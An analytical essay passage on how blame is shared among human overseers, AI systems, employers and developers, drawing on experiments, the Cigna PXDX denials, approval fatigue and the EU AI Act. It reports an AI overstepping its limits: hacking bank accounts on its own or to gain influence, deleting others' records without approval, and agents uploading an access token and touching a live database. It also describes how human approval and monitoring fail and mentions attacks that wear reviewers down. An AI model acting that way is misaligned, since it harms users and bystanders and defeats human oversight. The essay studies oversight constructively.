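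This pattern resembles the second hijacking experiment, in which people clearly held Bill less responsible only when a drug left him no choice. The drone overseers felt about as responsible with two buttons as with six. If workload has a similar effect, a reviewer who can approve or reject an action may feel fully responsible for the result, even with no time to work out which button to press.

No available action could have prevented the crash on the tenth flight, so people with six options were no more able to prevent it than people with one. They still felt more responsible, presumably because they thought another button would have worked. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might be tempted to offer overseers "pseudo-choices", which look like control but don't provide it.

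Another possible explanation is that some people felt responsible because of mistakes they had made in the first nine flights. People with only one action had made better decisions in those flights, because they could go wrong only by rejecting it. The others had crashed more drones when a correct action was available. Everyone answered the questionnaire at the end, so these earlier mistakes could have affected their answers.

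The experiment also measured how overseers judge themselves, which may differ from how other people would judge them. As Faas and colleagues acknowledge, participants did not rate the overseer's organization. A participant who blamed the company operating the drone for relying on a faulty system could not say so.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied observers instead. British and American participants read about Henry Brown, who uses a popular AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts. They rated how much they blamed Brown and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

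When Brown told the AI to break into the accounts, he received a blame rating of 87 and the AI received 47. When he asked it only to "generate money quickly" and it chose to hack on its own, he received 50 and the AI 74. People therefore blame a human less when an AI makes more of the decisions. This counts against the strongest version of Elish's hypothesis, in which the human takes the blame whatever the AI does.

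In a third version, Brown didn't ask the AI for anything. He told it about his political projects and his wish to fund a campaign, and it decided to acquire money to increase its own influence. Participants still gave him an average blame rating of 49. This may be the clearest sign of a moral crumple zone in these experiments, because it is hard to see what he did wrong. But the standard deviation was 35 points, so many participants must have blamed him heavily while many others blamed him very little. Some may have suspected him of hinting at what he wanted.

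Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI told Brown to generate money quickly and he decided to hack the bank. Brown received 94 points and the AI 26. In both roles, the human received at least 20 points more than the AI had received for doing the same thing. People apparently expect more of a human, even when they also blame the AI.

### An AI teammate instead of a colleague

Another way to test Elish's idea is to keep the person's job the same and change only who works beside them. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, using four studies with a total of 1,801 participants. In their stories, a bank employee assesses loan applications with either an AI system or another employee. An internal investigation finds that the team made a mistake, such as treating applicants unfairly because of their backgrounds.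 The story does not indicate which teammate was at fault.

Participants divided responsibility between the employee and the teammate on a slider from 0 to 100. They gave the employee between 7 and 14 points more when the teammate was an AI. The difference was smallest among people who imagined being the employee. They gave themselves 48 with an AI and 41 with a colleague. It was largest among people judging a stranger whose team had falsified clients' financial information. They gave the stranger about 65 with an AI and 51 with a colleague. A much less serious mistake, putting the wrong file numbers on applications, produced nearly the same result (65 and 54).

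Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived autonomy, meaning how freely each teammate seems to choose its actions. People may think an AI can act only within limits others have set, so the human looks like the one who could have questioned or overridden a decision.

In one study, 602 participants also compared the two teammates' autonomy. They saw the employee as more autonomous relative to an AI than relative to a human colleague. This difference statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which an AI teammate raised the responsibility participants assigned to the employee, leaving more than half of the effect unexplained. Nyilasy and colleagues did not vary autonomy, and they measured it after participants had assigned responsibility. Some participants may therefore have decided that the employee was at fault and then rated the employee as more autonomous to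 fit that judgment.

They also considered whether working with an AI threatens people's self-worth, and whether people think an AI lacks a mind. Neither idea explained the effect in their data.

Nyilasy and colleagues open their paper with an imagined dispute in which a loan officer insists that she followed the workflow, the vendor replies that its model only made recommendations, and the compliance unit can't identify any decisive action. In their studies, participants divided responsibility on a slider between the employee and the teammate, so they could not blame the bank, even if they thought it had designed a bad process.

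The slider also can't show whether people blamed the employee more than before. Suppose an observer rating blame on separate scales would give two human colleagues 60 out of 100 each, so that each has half of the total. If an AI that the observer would rate at 30 replaces one of them, the remaining human's share rises to 67%, although the observer still blames that person the same amount.

Separate ratings from another experiment suggest this may explain much of the effect. In *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,653 people in Germany. Each read about a physician who checks an image of a patient's breast for a tumour, with advice from either an AI or a colleague. The researchers also varied whether the adviser reported a tumour, whether the advice was right and whether the physician followed it. Participants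 rated several parties' moral responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 6. The table shows averages across correct and incorrect diagnoses.

| Party | Advice from a colleague | Advice from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 5.02 | 5.22 |
| Adviser | 3.49 | 1.78 |
| Hospital management | 2.70 | 3.10 |
| Colleague's instructors or AI's developers | 1.86 | 2.63 |

The physician's responsibility rating was only 0.2 points higher with an AI adviser than with a colleague (about 3% of the scale), but the AI received roughly half as much responsibility as the colleague. If participants had divided responsibility between physician and adviser in proportion to these averages, the physician's share would have been 59% with a colleague and 75% with an AI. That rise of 16 percentage points is larger than any Nyilasy and colleagues found in their studies.

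The two sets of experiments involve different jobs and countries, and the German averages include correct diagnoses, for which responsibility is closer to credit than to blame. Still, they show that shares can change a lot while people's opinion of the human hardly changes. Both results support the weaker claim that people do not hold someone less responsible when that person works with an AI.

Following the AI's advice does not seem to reduce the physician's blame either. When the diagnosis was wrong, participants held the physician about equally responsible whether the physician had accepted the AI's bad advice or overruled its good advice. But they rated the AI's responsibility at 2.72 if the physician had followed its bad advice and 0.87 if the physician had ignored its good advice. So participants noticed that the AI had misled the physician, but did not treat this as much of an excuse.

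### Blame for the hospital, the developer and the deployer

Krügel and colleagues also let participants hold the human's employer responsible, which none of the other experiments here did. Participants held the hospital's management more responsible when the physician's adviser was an AI than when it was a colleague. The difference was largest when the physician followed wrong advice, where management's responsibility was rated 3.19 with an AI adviser and 2.37 with a colleague.

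The likely reason is that people saw the AI as something the hospital had chosen to use, whereas a colleague's bad advice seemed more like the colleague's own mistake. The story didn't mention managers deciding to buy the system, so participants must have inferred that they did or assumed that managers answer for a hospital's equipment. If people can blame managers for an earlier decision that they only infer, they may blame them more for one they read about, such as setting an impossible workload.

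The hospital received more responsibility, but the physician's rating did not fall and was still the highest, so blame had not shifted away from the physician. The managers and developers received some of the responsibility that a human adviser would have had.

Krügel and colleagues instead emphasize that the combined ratings of all the humans involved were lower with an AI adviser (13.7 compared with 15.8 for wrong diagnoses). They worry that people who make mistakes alongside an AI might then be under less pressure to avoid them. But the AI replaces one of the humans, so the total covers one fewer person. Including the AI's own rating brings it to 15.6. On average, neither the physician nor the hospital's management received lower ratings.

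Carro and Lagnado also tested cases where the company that developed the AI was at fault. In one story, the developer had skipped safety tests that could have predicted the hacking. In another, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. The table compares blame in these stories with blame in the earlier ones, which did not mention a developer.

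| Story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown asks for money | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| Brown asks for money, and the developer had skipped tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Brown orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
| Brown orders the hacking, and the developer had ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |

When Brown made the innocent request, adding a careless developer lowered his blame by 13 points. The drop is more surprising because this version also added a reason to blame him. He goes grocery shopping and leaves the AI unsupervised, and the developer insists that users are supposed to watch it continuously. Of all the characters in these stories, Brown is the closest to an overseer who wasn't looking.

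This evidence that fault higher up can protect an overseer has several weaknesses. The figures with and without a developer come from separate experiments, so people were not randomly assigned to the two versions. The average participant was 38 in the earlier experiment and 46 in the later one. Only the earlier story included Brown's plan to fund a political campaign. In their first experiment, Carro and Lagnado used a version with neither the campaign nor the developer, and Brown received 45. The fall from that figure is less than 9 points, which could easily be chance in samples of 50 and 78 people.

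They also conclude that the developer's presence affected blame for the human but not for the AI. The AI's rating fell by about 5 points, less than the human's, and that change was not statistically significant. But a test comparing the two changes found no clear difference between them, so it is uncertain whether the developer drew blame away from the human in particular.

The final experiment suggests another explanation, that people may blame a person less when a story has more parties in it, even if they rate each party separately. This experiment had no developer, but it described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Brown's blame rating for the innocent request was only 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system, even though nobody new had done anything wrong. To find out whether the developer's carelessness mattered,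 researchers would need a version with a developer that had tested its system properly.

When Brown ordered the hacking, people blamed him just as much whether or not the developer was at fault. In the oil spill experiment, too, people could blame the company that made the decisions and still hold the installer largely responsible. An overloaded reviewer would at least not have wanted the harm, as the malicious Brown did. The reviewer may also have a better excuse than the Brown who went shopping, because that Brown chose to leave the AI alone and nobody had given him too much to supervise.

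All these participants could blame the AI, which a court would not normally allow. Nguyen and colleagues removed that option after the first round of their experiment. Of the 190 mock jurors in this part of their analysis, 36% had initially assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of the two stories they read.

Jurors blamed the AI more often when the company deploying it had also contributed to the harm. They gave the AI some fault in 40% of answers about a leaked manuscript and 37% of answers about lost business data, compared with 16% and 10% for two stories in which the company had not contributed. Some jurors seem to have been unsure how to distinguish a company from its product.

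The story about lost data most closely resembles overseeing an AI agent. A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website and gives it the password to a server he shares with a neighbour. To free up space, the AI deletes the neighbour's business records without asking for approval. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had not checked with anyone. Another gave it 35%, reasoning that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

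When fault could no longer be assigned to the AI, some of it shifted to the user in 48 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. In 16 of 95 answers, the user's share rose more than proportional scaling would explain. The legal rule can therefore turn a user into a moral crumple zone, but it clearly did so in only a minority of answers.

The users in these stories were private individuals, so jurors had no employer to blame. When an employee reviews an AI's work, vicarious liability could make the employer pay for any fault that jurors moved from the AI to the employee. Nguyen and colleagues discuss applying similar reasoning to the AI. If courts treated it like an employee of the company that deployed it, that company would be responsible for the AI's share of the fault. Under either rule, jurors could still think the human reviewer had been careless.

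### Why the results differ

Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed an AI much more than its user when the AI chose to commit a crime. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people held the human more responsible than the AI in most of their studies. Krügel and colleagues found a much larger gap in the same direction.

The differences probably have a lot to do with what readers knew about each party's actions. They knew that the AI had decided to hack the bank and that Brown had not suggested it. In the loan stories, they couldn't tell who had made the mistake, and many seem to have assumed that the human had more control. In the medical stories, the AI gave advice but the physician made the final diagnosis.

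This suggests that how a reviewer oversees an AI agent could affect how much they are blamed. Someone who approves each action before it happens is much like the physician, because the harm follows from their decision. Someone who watches the agent and can interrupt it is more like Brown, particularly if a log shows that the agent acted without permission. The second reviewer might receive less blame even if both had the same number of actions to check and too little time.

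Research on automated vehicles is similarly divided. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Awad and others in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both had made mistakes. They also cite a study by Franklin and others in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. Neither study alone is enough to conclude that people generally blame the human more or the machine more.

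Results also depend on whether people judge themselves or someone else. In their last study, Nyilasy and colleagues asked some participants to imagine being the bank employee and others to judge an employee called Jo. People gave themselves about 56 points when they worked with an AI, but gave Jo 64. With a human colleague, the figures were 45 and 55. Such a gap would follow from Isserow's argument about noticing our own excuses. So observers might hold the drone overseers, including those who had only one button to press, more responsible than the overseers held themselves.

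However, working with an AI raised responsibility by about the same amount from both points of view. People took more responsibility, as Nyilasy and colleagues had predicted. Earlier research on self-serving bias might instead suggest that people would protect themselves by blaming the AI, since nothing in the stories showed that they had made the mistake. An overloaded reviewer may also take responsibility and apologize for an error that nobody could have caught, which could make it harder for observers to see the workload as an excuse.

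Another difference is that the bank employee and the physician had a professional duty to make good decisions, while Brown was an ordinary user who may not have known he was supposed to supervise anything. In the path model's terms, their obligation was stronger than his. A paid reviewer whose only task is to catch an AI's mistakes has an even clearer obligation, so Brown's comparatively low ratings may be a poor guide to how people would judge one.

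### Workload and time per decision

None of the experiments in these five papers varied how many decisions the human had to make or how much time there was for each. Faas and colleagues gave every drone overseer the same seven seconds. Participants in the bank experiments did not learn how many loan applications the team had handled. Krügel and colleagues note in their introduction that physicians have to make more and more diagnoses each day and that an AI could reduce errors caused by fatigue or time pressure, but the story in their experiment included nothing about the physician's workload.

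The drone experiment still suggests how workload might matter. An overseer with one available action knows there is no choice, because five of the six buttons are grey. An overseer with a thousand actions to review can see two working buttons beside each one. The lack of time is just as real a constraint, but it doesn't appear on the screen. If people judge control by the options they can see, they may overlook how workload limits their own capacity and other people's.

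Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their result might reverse if people learned that the human had to follow fixed procedures or that the AI had broad authority to act. An impossible workload might have a similar effect, because it also limits what the human can do. But if researchers tested this with the same slider, any responsibility the employee lost would have to go to the AI, so they would not find out whether people blamed the bank.

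The story about the physician would be easier to adapt. One version could have the physician read 50 images in a shift, the hospital's own limit, and another could have the physician read 250. In both, the AI misses a tumour and the physician accepts its advice. Separate ratings of the physician, the hospital's management, the AI and its developers would show whether the heavier workload shifted blame from the physician to the management.

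Such an experiment should also include versions without an AI, because observers may judge the same workload differently when an AI is helping. Two hundred and fifty images might sound impossible for a physician working alone but reasonable for one whose software has already examined them all. A hospital could use the same argument to justify the higher number. The physician would then need to show how long it takes to check an image properly after the AI has given its advice. Observers are less likely to know that than how many patients a nurse can look after.

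## Human reviewers of thousands of automated decisions

The experiments on AI advice left out the number of decisions each person had to make, but a real case includes it. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

### Cigna's doctors and the PXDX list

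Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's reviewing doctors, called medical directors, were therefore overseers of the software that picked out claims to deny. The software, PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness and marked it for denial if it didn't match. Former employees said the doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening any patient's file, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took about ten seconds.

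Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test. The test had confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided in his favour, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal such a denial.

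Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that because the reviews took place after treatment, no patient lost care. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

The 1.2 seconds per claim is the time Cigna's doctors took, not the time Cigna allowed them. Cheryl Dopke, who signed van Terheyden's letter, denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that comes to about 40 hours, or one working week out of eight. Even if she had spent all 40 eight-hour days on these claims, she would have had about 9.5 seconds for each, still far too little to read a medical record. At five minutes per claim, the work would have occupied more than 30 doctors full time.

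The number of claims therefore made proper review impossible, and Cigna had set it up that way to save money. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors. Cigna had previously paid many small claims because an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, which made paying cheaper. In 2014 the company estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Unlike Shirley Keck's hospital, which had pointed to a national shortage of nurses, Cigna did not mention a shortage of doctors in its reply to the reporters.

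### Did 1.2 seconds excuse the doctors?

Most of the criticism was directed at Cigna. Two organizations that accredit health insurers opened investigations, and a committee of the US House of Representatives asked the company for its memos on whether PXDX was legal. Dave Jones, a former insurance commissioner of California, found it hard to imagine that reviews lasting only seconds complied with state law.

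The doctors drew some criticism too. ProPublica printed the names of three of them beside their denial totals, and the House committee also asked how many claims individual medical directors had denied. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty meeting the state's requirement to be objective and flexible. Van Terheyden had suspected from the letter's vague wording that Dopke had not taken much care with his case.

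An average over 300,000 denials can't be the result of one careless doctor, so it is strong evidence against whoever designed the process. It also counts against the doctors, because nobody could sign fifty denials in ten seconds and believe they had reviewed them. Unlike the nurse in the invented case, who failed to notice an alarm, these doctors knew what they were leaving undone. Under the path model, observers would judge their reasons for signing. A doctor who expected to lose the job for refusing would have a better reason than one who didn't mind signing. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the system was unfair to patients, and one called it "very frustrating", but their accounts don't show what would have happened to a doctor who refused.

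An impossible workload therefore seems to be a better excuse for missing an error than for signing something that implies a review. This conclusion is based on how critics and regulators reacted, and the general public may react differently.

The California lawsuit names only companies as defendants. Two Cigna members filed it in July 2023, according to The Hospitalist and InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), six plaintiffs sued two Cigna companies and "Does 1 through 50", a placeholder for unidentified defendants. The plaintiffs may still have blamed the doctors. Their first claim was for unpaid insurance benefits, which an insurer's medical directors can't owe. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they described Cigna's physicians as using PXDX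 to deny thousands of claims without meaningful review.

In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the lawsuit proceed. He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also agreed with Cigna that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to complain that PXDX had denied their treatment. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two plaintiffs remained in August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the lawyers were sharing witnesses with a similar class action in Connecticut. The two sides proposed 29 October as the date for the plaintiffs to file their arguments for representing a wider class. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

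### How many agents one person supervises

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as files, databases and web browsers. They could put far more people in a position like that of Cigna's doctors, though most users are still far from it.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. According to Buteau's summary of the paper, *Agentic AI turns work into delegation*, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at once, while 28.6% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the top 1% of its internal users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. That would take seven or eight agents running throughout an eight-hour day,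 or two or three running for 24 hours.

The figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are similar. In *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, jellyfishresearch found that over 30 days, 84% of users never ran more than two sessions at once and only 4.7% reached four. Even people who sometimes ran several spent most of their active time with one. These figures exclude agents that a session starts by itself, so the number of agents at work may be higher.

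Some experienced users already find running a handful of agents exhausting. Osmani's *Your parallel Agent limit* repeats the programmer Simon Willison's remark that running four agents in parallel leaves a person worn out by 11 am. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes a growing number of heavy users who feel mentally fried. But these are anecdotes from enthusiasts, most of whom chose how many agents to run.

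### Approval fatigue

The number of agents matters less to an overseer than the number of decisions they produce. Many agents stop and ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses "approval fatigue", in which people approve so many of these requests that they stop paying close attention.

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve those too. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they seem to have scrutinized plans much more than permission requests.

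Anthropic also ran a more direct test, in which a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

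The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, although they knew someone was evaluating them. People who click quickly may also reach the fiftieth request more often than people who read each one, which could explain part of the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic also presented these results as a reason to replace human approval with its own product. But the overall figure is so low that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

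Mitchell and colleagues argue that fatigue is only part of the problem. People who delegate a task to an agent get less practice at the skill they need to judge its work. Developers may also use approvals as a sign of quality when they train the next version of an agent. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, agents could learn to write smooth summaries instead of informative ones. The article is a position paper that draws on earlier research, and its claim about training is a warning about what could happen.

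If reviewers' attention fades after dozens of requests, an employer has less excuse for being surprised by a reviewer's mistake. Managers who know this can foresee that someone who answers thousands will approve a harmful one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts that spread the work among several people. An employer that used none of these would have ignored some fairly cheap precautions.

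### A day with 3,000 actions

Suppose a company employs one person to review the work of 200 agents, each of which takes 15 actions a day that could do harm. To review all 3,000 actions in an eight-hour day without breaks, the reviewer would have 9.6 seconds for each, almost exactly what Dopke would have had if she had spent all her time on PXDX.

If it takes 60 seconds to examine an action properly, the reviewer can examine 480 of the 3,000 actions, or 16%. If the reviewer recognizes 80% of the harmful actions among those, and the other 2,520 actions go ahead unexamined, the reviewer will stop about 13% of all harmful actions. If one action in a thousand is harmful, the agents will attempt three harmful actions a day, and about 13 a week will get past the reviewer.

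The assumed detection rate of 80% is generous compared with the rates Anthropic's testers achieved. The table shows the results with the testers' rates instead, and with the automated check.

| Method of review | Actions examined | Detection rate | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds each, for as many as possible | 16% | 80% | 13% |
| The same, with the testers' early detection rate | 16% | 17% | 3% |
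| A quick look at every action, with the testers' late detection rate | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| The automated check on every action | 100% | 89% | 89% |

These comparisons are rough because the testers were not required to spend a minute on careful study, and real agents may do harm in less obvious ways. A sensible reviewer would also examine the riskiest actions first, which could raise the first figure well above 13% if the reviewer can tell which actions are risky without examining them.

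The result also depends on whether the agents wait for approval. If they do, a careful reviewer lets no unexamined action through, but 2,520 actions are still waiting at the end of the day. The company would see the reviewer holding up most of its work. A manager could later say, truthfully, that nobody had forced the reviewer to approve anything, even if the reviewer could only keep up by approving most actions almost unread.

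An employer could also have an automated check screen actions before they reach the reviewer. In Anthropic's own traffic, its check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of safe actions, which would be about 12 a day out of 3,000, few enough for the reviewer to study them all. But the check also let through 17% of the real dangerous actions in Anthropic's test, a small sample of 52, and the reviewer might never see such actions. It would be hard to blame the reviewer for missing them. It would be easier to blame a company that could have used such a check but left one person to click through everything.

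### How this reviewer differs from a nurse or a controller

Suppose the reviewer lets through an action that deletes a customer's records. The reviewer's capacity was at least as limited as that of the nurse with eight patients or Peter Nielsen at his two workstations in Zurich. But observers would have different information about that limit than in those two cases.

No accepted figure exists for how many agents one person can supervise. Lawyers in Keck's case could compare the hospital's staffing with its own standard, but there was no such figure in Hadiza Bawa-Garba's case, and a High Court judge thought she should have coped. Judging by these cases, the lack of a ratio should make it harder to excuse the reviewer or blame the employer, though the evidence is weak because the two cases differ in many other ways. The seconds available per decision might be a usable measure instead. Readers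 could see without medical training that 1.2 seconds was too short, but 9.6 seconds could sound long enough to read one line of code. A count of agents could also mislead people, as the count of three aircraft did in Zurich, because one agent that moves money may need more attention than fifty that sort documents.

The work is also harder to see. Keck's daughter could see the nurses, but a customer whose records have disappeared will never meet the reviewer. People are therefore likely to blame the reviewer more, or at least to overlook the workload as a reason to blame the reviewer less. However, computers can record exactly when each request arrived and how long the reviewer spent on it, in more detail than any hospital roster. These records can reveal the workload only to people who can obtain them. The public learned about PXDX from a leaked internal spreadsheet that Cigna had created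 to track how many claims each doctor handled.

The same records show that the reviewer approved the harmful action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a shared design in which an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after "an explicit, recorded decision". The nurse left no comparable record, because she never decided to ignore the alarm. Clicking to approve probably makes the reviewer look more at fault, because the reviewer did something rather than only failing to notice a problem. The doctor's name on each Cigna denial letter had a similar effect. Judging by the German experiment on breast images, people would do little to excuse the reviewer for following the AI's recommendation, though a log of 3,000 approvals in one day might change their minds.

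Someone may also have tricked the reviewer into approving a decision. The Singapore document cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. Observers might then blame the attacker, though an employer that knew about such attacks could have foreseen this one.

The nurse was restarting another patient's drip when the alarm sounded, so she failed at one part of her job while doing another. A reviewer whose whole job is to catch errors can't point to a competing duty, only to other errors they had to catch. Such a clear obligation should increase blame. Physicians judged the nurse more harshly in the 2002 survey, which offers some indirect support if they did so because they knew her duties better.

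Many people who supervise agents in 2026 have a less clear duty. Mitchell and colleagues point out that they are users who want the agent to finish a task and must also oversee it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when necessary. Oversight is only part of that engineer's work, but because the engineer decides how many sessions to open, observers could reasonably blame someone like this more than an employee whose manager assigned 200 agents.

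People can blame an AI agent, unlike a heart monitor, but this may not protect a reviewer who approves each of its actions. Such a reviewer is more like the physician in the German experiment, whom an AI adviser did not protect from blame, than the user in the bank-hacking experiment, whom the AI partly protected. The AI might even increase blame for the employer, as it did for the physician's hospital.

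### What the EU AI Act requires of employers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight one of its main safeguards for high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring and lending. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and override or reverse it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

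Article 26 of the Act requires an organization that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An employer that assigned one person 3,000 consequential decisions a day would have trouble showing that it had complied. The requirement could therefore help observers see the workload as the employer's responsibility, much as the Joint Commission's rule on adequate staffing does for American hospitals.

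But unlike California's law on nurses, neither rule sets a number, so Europeans would have to argue about what support is "necessary". Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general contain little about whether an overseer can realistically meet the requirements at each decision. Most ordinary coding agents would also fall outside the high-risk category.

Requiring that overseers have authority could even work against them, by making them more likely to become moral crumple zones. The Act also requires that they have support, which is meant to make their authority usable, so an observer who is told about the authority should also be told how many decisions the overseer had to review.

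### Whom companies blamed when agents did damage

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved inside the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change a live database. In an account published in 2026, Anthropic attributed all three incidents to an "overeager" model that went beyond what the user intended, and did not name any engineer who should have stopped it.

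Its later article treats human approval in the same way. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those using the automated check. Anthropic argued that permission requests placed too much of the burden of review on users, and did not criticize the users themselves.

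This is close to James Reason's system approach, but Anthropic had its own reasons to adopt it. It had built both the agent and the approval process, and was recommending a replacement for that process. It was also describing its own staff and customers, and it reported no harm to anyone outside the company in the three logged incidents. These accounts are therefore poor evidence of whether individual reviewers took the blame for other incidents in 2026. An employer that had bought its agents from another company and had to answer to an injured customer could still blame the reviewer for approving the action.
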